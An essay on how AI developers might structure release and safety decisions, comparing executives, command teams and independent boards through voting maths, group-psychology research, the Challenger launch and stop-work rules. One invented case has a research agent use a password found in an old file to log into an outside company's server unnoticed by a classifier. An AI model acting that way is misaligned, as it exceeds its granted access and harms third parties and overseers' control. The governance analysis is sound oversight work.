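Supporters of an independent veto want any one reviewer to be able to block a release, rather than requiring a majority vote. Suppose each of the five reviewers spots a real flaw 70 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 30 percent of the time. A flawed model gets through only if all five miss the flaw, which happens 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400. A safe model gets through only if nobody raises a false alarm, which happens 0.7⁵ of the time, or 17 percent, so the board blocks about 83 percent of safe models.

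A company could also require two objections, or four. For each rule, the last column of the table shows how many times worse missing a serious flaw must be than blocking a safe model for that rule to be the best choice. It assumes that one model in ten has a serious flaw.

| Objections needed to block | Flawed models blocked | Safe models blocked | Best if a missed flaw is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
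| One | 99.8% | 83% | More than 114 |
| Two | 97% | 47% | 21 to 114 |
| Three | 84% | 16% | 4 to 21 |
| Four | 53% | 3% | 0.7 to 4 |
| Five | 17% | 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.7 |

If ten of 100 models are flawed, blocking a release after one objection instead of two catches another 0.28 flawed models on average, but also blocks another 32 safe ones. That is about 114 more safe models blocked for each additional flawed one caught (32 ÷ 0.28).

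In the earlier illustration, misuse of a model with published weights did over 1,100 times as much harm as a week's delay. If every missed flaw led to that harm and a block meant only one more week of tests, a single objection should be enough to block release. If a block meant half a year's delay, misuse would do about 44 times as much harm as the delay, and the company should require two objections. So a veto is easier to defend when each block delays release only briefly.

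Letting any one reviewer block a release is also easier to defend when reviewers have clear standards. If those standards cut each reviewer's false alarms to one in 100 safe models, five reviewers with that power would stop only about 5 percent of safe models. This may be part of why the Navy can accept several possible refusals for each submarine.

### Many readers of one report

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. On a real board, they probably all read the same evaluation report, so a misleading report would mislead them all.

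Suppose all reviewers read the same report, which supports the wrong verdict one time in five, and each reviewer reaches the verdict it supports five times in six. One reviewer alone is right 70 percent of the time (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6). A majority of five is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 79 percent. If the reviewers' errors were independent, those figures would be 84 and 90 percent. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the figure above 80 percent, because the report supports the right verdict only 80 percent of the time.

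Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, write that decision-makers share the same evidence in arguably all court cases and in many expert panels. Reviewers who ignored the shared report would be more independent but would know less. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence.

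A developer can ease the tension by paying for a second source of evidence instead of a bigger board. The specialists' week with the model is one such source, as long as the board sees their findings in full.

### What members leave unsaid

Even when members know different things, they may not tell one another. Suppose three reviewers all know the same three reasons to launch (L1 to L3) and one reason to wait (W1). Each also knows one more reason to wait that the others don't.

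| Reviewer | Reasons to launch | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | L1, L2, L3 | W1, W2 |
| Security engineer | L1, L2, L3 | W1, W3 |
| Policy specialist | L1, L2, L3 | W1, W4 |

Each reviewer on a board might know the same three reasons to launch and only two reasons to wait, while the board as a whole knows four reasons to wait. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates it with two job candidates. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, a simulated political caucus. When every member had all the information, groups chose the better candidate 83 percent of the time. When each member had only part of it, and that part made the better candidate look worse, groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred before the discussion.

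Stasser and Titus found that discussion centred on facts that everyone already knew and facts that supported members' existing preferences. Some of this would happen by chance. If each of three people has a 50 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has an 88 percent chance of coming up, compared with 50 percent for a fact that only one of them knows.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, they found that groups often failed to share the specialist information each member had. In an experiment in Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The only part of the discussion that affected the quality of their decisions was how much unshared information came up. Going over facts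 they all knew did not help.

Groups may also take more risk than their members would alone. Five decades of research have given mixed results, but *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which covers 33 articles, found an overall shift towards risk. This finding and Storr's complaint that committees settle on whatever everyone can accept are reasons to be wary of having seven reviewers talk until they agree.

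### What helps people share

PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists several easy remedies for poor information sharing, taken from a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues. People mention more of what only they know if someone has told them to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. It also helps if members disagree, and if they know each other's areas of expertise.

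Before anyone speaks, a board could ask each member to write down the evidence they find most important and how likely they think serious harm is. The chair should collect these notes privately. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who have committed to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it, so announcing seven verdicts at the start could make the problem worse. In the example in the table above, the chair would see W2, W3 and W4 in the notes and could ask about each.

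Other remedies assign people a side to argue. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups with assigned advocates discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a board most needs help.

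An experiment in *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, gives King's model some support. Small groups tried to identify the culprit in a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to get it right. When each member had clues that nobody else had, groups that included people who already knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew while the strangers only added up their opinions. A release team whose biologist and security engineer work together every day should therefore be better at combining what each of them knows, but a panel of strangers may be the better choice if all the members have read only the same report.

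### The night before Challenger

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 involved many experts, a long discussion and a formal chain of approval. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. NASA knew that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle. On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what happened next.

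Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, gathered the engineers at the company's Utah plant. Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site, asked for a conference call with NASA and told colleagues that the decision should be an engineering one. The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people in Utah, in Florida and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

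Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber would be harder and slower to seal. After the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, engineers had found jet-black grease behind the first O-ring, a sign that hot gas had got past it. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on that flight.

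Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. People on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, but he couldn't. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the company's reasoning. Joe Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programmes, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. He then asked for five minutes to talk to his colleagues off the line.

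They took about 30 minutes. Another engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the grease, but both stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) agreed to recommend the launch, and nobody polled Boisjoly. When the call resumed at about 11, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

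McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida, and said he would not want to have to defend the launch to a board of inquiry. The shuttle took off at 11:38 the next morning. The temperature was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

### How the burden of proof shifted

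Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready, but that night its engineers were trying to prove that the boosters would fail. Lund told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and admitted that he hadn't noticed the change until days later. The engineers could not have met this standard, since seals had leaked before without destroying a shuttle. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing 17 years later had the same problem.

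The same thing happened on the morning of the launch with a different danger. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because ice covered the launch tower. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal, and the commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. But it also criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe. (The ice did not cause the accident.)

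A release rule can settle this in advance by stating what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In the biology example, the specialists cannot prove that the model would help someone grow a pathogen. If the rule requires that proof to stop a launch, the launch will go ahead whatever they say at the meeting.

### Who decided

The decision formally belonged to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, ranked below him. Neither knew that Thiokol had objected. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by telephone that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level. Reinartz told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the dispute higher. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol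 had been concerned and that the matter was resolved.

The launch had one person in charge, as the generals recommend, but Moore couldn't weigh an objection that nobody had passed on to him. Thiokol also had something close to a veto, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice, but it gave this up when its managers changed their minds. The commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and to accommodate a major customer. This is a good argument for giving a veto only to people who do not depend on the launch.

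Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had decided to support it, and this was the most important fact that night. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known. Reinartz's question to everyone on the call was a poor way to find out, because an engineer would have had to contradict the company's managers in front of their customer. If each engineer's written view had been sent to Moore with Kilminster's recommendation, the opposition would have been harder to miss.

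### Two explanations of the launch

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed failed communication. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the people who made the decision had known all the facts. NASA had formally restricted launches since 1985 because of damage to the seals, and Mulloy had waived the restriction six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The commission was also troubled that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems within Marshall instead of reporting them.

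In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but discovered that they had followed them. A waiver, for example, was a signed record of an extra review, though the commissioners had taken it to mean that Mulloy ignored the restriction. The words "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for every part of the shuttle.

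Vaughan traced the decisions about the seals back to 1977 and found the same steps again and again. Engineers noticed damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and then redefined it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight made that judgement a precedent. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced many of these analyses, so the contrast between careful engineers and reckless managers is too simple.

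She also found that the formal reviews hid the problem. Day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. She thought the commission made a similar mistake. There were 15 working engineers on the call, but it took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Both accounts can be true, because engineers who privately supported the launch may have said nothing.

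Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since he and Thompson argued against the launch until nobody would listen, and Mason and Lund could have listened. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* says that most people blamed groupthink, the pressure to agree, until Vaughan's book appeared in 1996. Groupthink never fitted well with an argument that lasted more than two hours.

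The commission's account seems to explain the final night better, when people who could have stopped the launch did not hear about the engineers' objections, while Vaughan's seems to better explain the years before. Aldrich testified that he did receive reports of damaged seals, but that they described each new case as no cause for concern. Better reporting in those years would therefore have given Moore more of the same reassurances.

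Vaughan's account also raises a problem for King's, because the common understanding that lets a command team work quickly can include a shared mistake about what is safe. A release team that has approved eight models with a slightly leaky filter may approve the ninth because nothing went wrong with the others. An outsider who asked about the original standard would be more likely to notice that the filter doesn't meet it.

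### When to trust one person's instinct

The generals could answer that a good commander often sees what a group would miss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined that claim together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' errors, and Klein had spent much of his studying their successes. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly didn't.

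Klein and his colleagues studied fire crew commanders, expecting them to choose between two plans. Usually the commanders thought of only one. They imagined how it would work, fixed any problem they noticed and went ahead. They could do this because they had learned from more than a decade of fighting fires to recognise, for instance, when a building was about to collapse. In another study, nurses in newborn intensive care units recognised dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers later identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

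As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure of them.

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Judging fires and sick infants meets both conditions, but long-term political forecasting does not, and experienced experts were no better at it than people who read the newspapers. Confidence is a poor guide because people can feel equally certain with or without skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus among researchers that expertise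 develops only under certain conditions.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as an activity full of uncertainty in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds of success. An experienced general's instinct about a battle may therefore deserve some trust.

### Whether AI releases meet the conditions

An executive at an AI developer gets much less practice. If a major model comes out every 110 days, the executive will make about 33 release decisions in ten years, fewer than a busy fire commander might make in a few months. The models also change, so a sign that was reliable for one may be useless for the next. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, so an executive who concluded from experience with those models that weak safeguards do no harm would be mistaken.

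Feedback on release decisions is slow and often misleading. Suppose each launch has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster under a careful executive and a 4 percent chance under a careless one. After 33 launches, the careful executive has about a 51 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has about a 26 percent chance. People learn even less from a blocked launch, because nobody finds out whether the model would have been safe.

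The decision to release a frontier model therefore fails both conditions at present, and neither an executive's nor a board's gut feeling about it deserves much weight. Seven people who have had no chance to learn the signs will not gain the skill by meeting, although they may become more confident.

But Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not others. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Some people at an AI developer do get quick, clear feedback. A tester who tries to get round a filter learns within seconds whether the attempt worked, and can try hundreds of times a week. An engineer who watches running agents sees both normal and strange behaviour every day. If the tester senses that the filter is weak, the executive should take that seriously, even before the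 tester can explain why. The executive should give much less weight to the tester's opinion on whether anyone will actually grow a pathogen.

Simple statistical rules often beat experts when the available signs predict the outcome only weakly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which such rules did better than experts in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. But a developer can't yet rely on a formula for release decisions, because building one takes many similar cases and a clear measure of what went wrong.

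Both psychologists recommend a "premortem" for big plans. The team imagines that the plan has failed badly, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. The exercise draws out doubts that people stop mentioning once an organisation has committed itself. In the biology example, someone would probably write that the specialists had only a week.

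## How each design would handle three safety decisions

Different designs do better on speed, responsibility and quality of judgement, so they are easier to compare using specific decisions. Suppose a developer can choose a single accountable executive, a command collective, or an independent board that can block what an executive proposes. Assume each is a good example of its kind, so the executive sees raw results and can postpone a launch, the collective has rehearsed, and the board has its own technical staff. The three cases and their timings are invented.

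### A disputed test two weeks before launch

The model in the biology example is now two weeks from launch. The two specialists gave their view a week ago and still disagree with the results of the automated tests. They think three more weeks with the model would resolve the disagreement.

A single executive could read both sets of results on Monday, call the specialists on Tuesday and order the extra testing on Wednesday, which would delay the launch by about a week and a half. The executive would answer to the directors for the delay, or for launching without the tests. This could go wrong if the executive talks to the specialists for only 20 minutes but to the sales department every day.

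In a command collective, the biology deputy would have extended the specialists' time a week ago, on the afternoon they reported, without asking anyone. The testing would finish on the launch date, and the head would decide then. The head would be accountable for the launch and the deputy for the testing. But the same team chose the danger threshold and the filter, so it may spend those three weeks looking for reasons the specialists are wrong.

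An independent board would first want a written case from the executive. If it spends a week reading the case and then asks for three weeks of testing, the launch is two weeks late. The board has to justify a refusal, but if it approves the model, the executive is still accountable for launching it. The board could fail if it gets the papers too late, or if it refuses a release mainly to protect its members from blame.

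Based on the earlier cost-of-delay figures, two extra weeks are worthwhile if the company plans to publish the weights, but probably not if it can withdraw the model. The collective saves the most time, while the board is the least likely to give in to pressure to meet the launch date. A company can get both advantages by having the deputy start the tests long before the board begins reading.

### An agent on someone else's server

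At 2:40 on a Sunday morning, a monitoring engineer notices that a research agent has found a password in an old file and used it to log in to a shipping company's server. The login looked normal, so the automatic classifier let it through. Another 60 agents are working from the same instructions.

| Design | Who halts the agents | Time to halt | Who answers afterwards | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
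| Single executive | The executive, by phone | 10 to 40 minutes | The executive | The executive sleeps through the call and the engineer waits |
| Command collective | The cybersecurity deputy on duty | About 5 minutes | The deputy for the halt, the head for the arrangements | Nobody is sure which deputy is on duty |
| Independent board | The members, if they have the power to order a halt | 12 hours or more | The board for the delay, management for the agent | The members cannot meet in time |

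A veto doesn't suit this decision because it lets a board block a proposal, and here the agents are already running and nobody has proposed anything. The board could be more useful on Monday, when someone wants to turn the agents back on and there is time to ask whether anyone knows what went wrong.

The halt also needs some thought, because stopping the agent abruptly while it is moving the shipping company's files might leave them unreadable. Someone has to save the records and warn the company too. A team that has rehearsed will have a list of these steps, whereas an executive woken at three in the morning has to work them out.

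### A rival's model as a reason to launch

The last case concerns a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water and power plants. Its safeguards stop casual misuse but not a patient attacker. The head of sales expects a rival to launch a similar model within a month, and argues that holding the model back would protect nobody.

Let q be the chance that the rival launches, and m the share of the harm that the company's own launch would still add if the rival does. Compared with a launch that no rival matches, the expected added harm is:

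(1 − q) + q × m

If the rival is 80 percent likely to launch, and the company's model would then add only a tenth of the harm it would cause alone, the expected added harm is 0.2 + 0.08, or 28 percent of the full amount. The sales argument includes only the tenth. More than two-thirds of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the rival doesn't launch, and the company could avoid that part by waiting to see whether it does. The rival may also be making the same argument, in which case each company launches because it expects the other to.

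A single executive could decide in a day and would clearly answer for the result, but would have a lot to gain from believing that the rival's launch is certain. A collective might take two or three days. Its deputies know their own model well, but they know no more than anyone else about the rival's, and they work for the same company as the executive. An independent board might need two weeks to find out what the rival is planning and how good its safeguards are. Both the board and the executive would have to explain a launch.

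The board seems the best of the three designs here because the main danger is wishful thinking. Anthropic already sends arguments of this kind to its directors and trustees when those arguments play a major role. The board could still fail if the rival launches during the review, because the refusal would then look pointless and the board would face heavy pressure to give way.

### Anyone may stop, one person may restart

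No design is best in all three cases, so a developer might want to combine designs. Several industries have rules that do this, and one of the simplest is stop-work authority.

Since 2013, US offshore oil and gas rules in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) have given everyone on a rig the authority to stop dangerous work "without fear of reprisal". Anyone who hears an order to stop must obey it immediately. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" can decide that the danger has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. It makes sense to let many people stop the work but only one restart it, because a mistaken restart may kill people, while a mistaken stop usually means a delay of a few hours. Under this kind of rule, the monitoring engineer would halt all 61 agents at 2:41 without calling anyone.

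People who have the right to stop work may not use it. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, BP and Transocean, the companies behind the drilling, let any employee call a stop. The US Chemical Safety Board found that this was not enough. According to its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), most frontline workers felt comfortable identifying hazards, but their supervisors thought the workers sometimes missed the major ones. As one person put it, "they don't know what they don't know". Fear may also have mattered. In a confidential survey a few weeks before the explosion, many of the crew said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, according to SEJ's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, which summarises a New York Times report.

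Aviation has better data. Airlines tell pilots to break off an unstable approach and climb away, which is called a go-around. *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017) says that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots go around in only about 3 percent of those cases. Out of 10,000 approaches, 400 would be unstable, and pilots would break off 12 and continue with 388. Nearly all of the 388 end safely, so pilots probably learn to think they were right to continue.

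Blajev and Curtis found that pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, that managers paid little attention when pilots ignored them, and that both groups underestimated the risk. But crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, going around every time the criteria required it would produce about 40 such outcomes in the same 10,000 approaches. So the low figure partly reflects a rule that requires too many go-arounds.

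People stop work more readily when stopping causes them little trouble. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of observation at a water utility, including days on the road with six repair crews. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew. They saw this as the best way to get the job done, not as a safety decision. Written procedures rarely made them stop, because the next crew would have had the same problem. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) also concluded that stopping depends on circumstances as well as on the worker's willingness.

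An AI developer could therefore give the engineer somewhere to move the agents' work, such as a copy of the system with no internet access. It could also follow up every ignored warning without punishing anyone, as Blajev and Curtis recommend for unstable landings. They think automatic alerts may help most.

False alarms under stop-work authority waste some working time. The policy can also be unfair to the people it is meant to protect because, as Havinga and colleagues point out, such policies often turn the right to stop into a duty. If the engineer had missed the login, the company could have blamed the engineer without asking who left the password in the file.

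### Acting unless overruled

The US Navy has a rule, called command by negation, for people who need to do more than stop an activity. *JP 3-32*, the American doctrine for maritime operations, describes how the officer in charge of a force gives separate commanders control of tasks such as air defence and hunting submarines. Each commander acts without delay and keeps the officer informed, and the officer steps in only to overrule them. Allied navies call this "command by veto". It suits ships that are far apart and may have little time to respond to an attack, but it depends on planning the responses beforehand.

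The force's coordinators, who manage shared resources such as helicopters, don't have this freedom and act only on instructions. Only one commander at a time controls where a ship goes, even if several are using its weapons and sensors. A developer could similarly let its cybersecurity deputy block accounts unless overruled, but require the staff who allocate computing power to wait for instructions.

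The published arguments about this rule are mostly opinion. Two officers wrote about it as students at the Naval War College, and neither measured how well it works. In *Future Warfare and the Viability of Command by Negation*, Higgins (1996) predicted that the rule would not survive because better communications would tempt senior commanders to direct everything themselves. It was still central to Navy doctrine 21 years later, when Schaub (2017) complained in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* that it slows decisions, relies on fragile networks and discourages initiative by implying a lack of trust. Schaub treats the rule as a requirement for approval, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to act without delay. Still, a nervous superior could easily make it one by overruling people too often.

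With command by negation, the head gives up the chance to consider an action before it happens, which is acceptable if the head can undo the action. An executive who thinks the deputy has made a filter too strict can loosen it in a minute, but nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights.

### When the board does not reply

A reply deadline stops a board from delaying a launch indefinitely, but someone has to decide beforehand whether the launch can go ahead if the board misses the deadline. American drug regulation treats trials and sales differently. A company can generally start a small, closely watched trial of a new drug in people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. But it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date.

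A developer could do the same. If the board hasn't replied within five working days, the executive could offer the model to 200 vetted users but not to the public.

Each default gives someone an incentive to abuse it. If silence means consent, management can send the board 900 pages just before a holiday, leaving too little time to read them. If silence means refusal, the board can block a launch without giving reasons, and nobody has to answer for the delay. The company could start the review period only when the board's staff confirm that the file is complete, and send the decision to the directors if the board misses the deadline. This would take up some of the directors' time, and the board might deliberately miss the deadline to avoid a hard decision.

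Anthropic's policy sets no default outcome if outside reviewers miss their 30-day deadline, so in practice the executives' earlier decision stands.

### Who is on duty

The five-minute halt in the table depends on a deputy being awake. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs at least five people on 40-hour weeks to have one on duty at all times. All five must be competent to make the decision and have the authority to make it without checking with anyone.

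Handovers are a weak point. If the engineer calls at 2:58 and the shift changes at 3:00, each deputy may assume the other will deal with the agent. The US offshore rules in the eCFR require everyone to know who is in charge at all times, including during a handover. A developer could have the outgoing deputy stay in charge until the next one confirms by name. The rules also let the person with ultimate authority take whatever action they think most effective in an emergency, without looking for a procedure that fits.

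With deputies on call, the company loses some consistency, because five people will not all judge the same case alike. The head also has to answer for halts that deputies order while the head is asleep, as a military commander would. A deputy who knows less about the rest of the business may stop something important, such as an agent helping a hospital, and the head should decide in advance how many such mistakes are acceptable.

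### Dissent that reaches the directors

These rules help people act quickly, but they don't ensure that anyone hears an objection to a launch. To hear objections, the directors could receive the executive's recommendation together with a page of reasons written by the specialists. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had no such way to reach the person who made the decision.

Besides the internal feedback on its Risk Reports, Anthropic updates the directors quarterly on reported breaches of the policy and tells them promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Its agreements with current and former employees cannot stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but a quarterly update would probably be too late for a launch two weeks away. Dissent about a launch needs its own deadline, perhaps three days before the decision,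 and a written answer.

It's not clear how much a formal right to object helps. Havinga and colleagues note that assertiveness training made some people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises, but that researchers had not found that the broader programmes that included it improved safety. How the listener reacts also matters, because specialists may not bother to write if the directors never replied to earlier ones.

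Written dissent also makes people less frank in some ways, because a court may later read it. Dissenters may write defensively, and the company's lawyers may discourage objections in writing. Directors who receive 40 objections before every launch will also soon stop reading them closely. Limiting each objection to one page and letting people who agree sign the same one would help.

### Combining the rules

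A combined design might handle the agent on the shipping company's server as follows. The engineer halts the agents at 2:41, and the deputy on duty takes over and sends a warning by 3:15. The head hears about it at seven and could overrule the deputy, but doesn't. On Wednesday the head proposes a restart, and the independent board has two days to refuse. If the board doesn't respond, the agents stay off and the directors decide whether to restart them.

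This arrangement uses each of the three designs for a different part of the problem, which makes it complicated. Silence counts as consent when the deputy acts but as refusal when the head proposes a restart, and a tired employee could easily confuse the two. People may also take less care if they think someone later in the process will catch their mistakes. The company therefore needs to agree in advance on a short list of who makes which decisions.

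| Type of decision | Best match | Assumption on which the match depends |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a running agent | Command collective, with stop-work authority for everyone | Staff can recognise the danger, and a mistaken halt does little harm |
| Warning an outside organisation | Command collective, through the deputy on duty | An early, incomplete warning is more useful than a full one later |
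| Tightening a filter or blocking an account | Command collective, with command by negation | The head hears quickly and can undo the action |
| Restarting agents after a serious incident | Single executive, with an independent veto | Keeping the agents off for a few days costs little |
| A trial with a few vetted users | Single executive, with the board's silence counting as consent | The company can withdraw the model, and the vetting works |
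| A public release with clear test results | Single executive, advised by a command collective | The tests detect the dangers that matter |
| A public release with disputed results, or any release of weights | Independent board, with silence counting as refusal | The board has clear standards and sees the dissent in full |
| A release justified by a rival's plans | Independent board, with silence counting as refusal | The board can learn enough about the rival and withstand pressure to give way |
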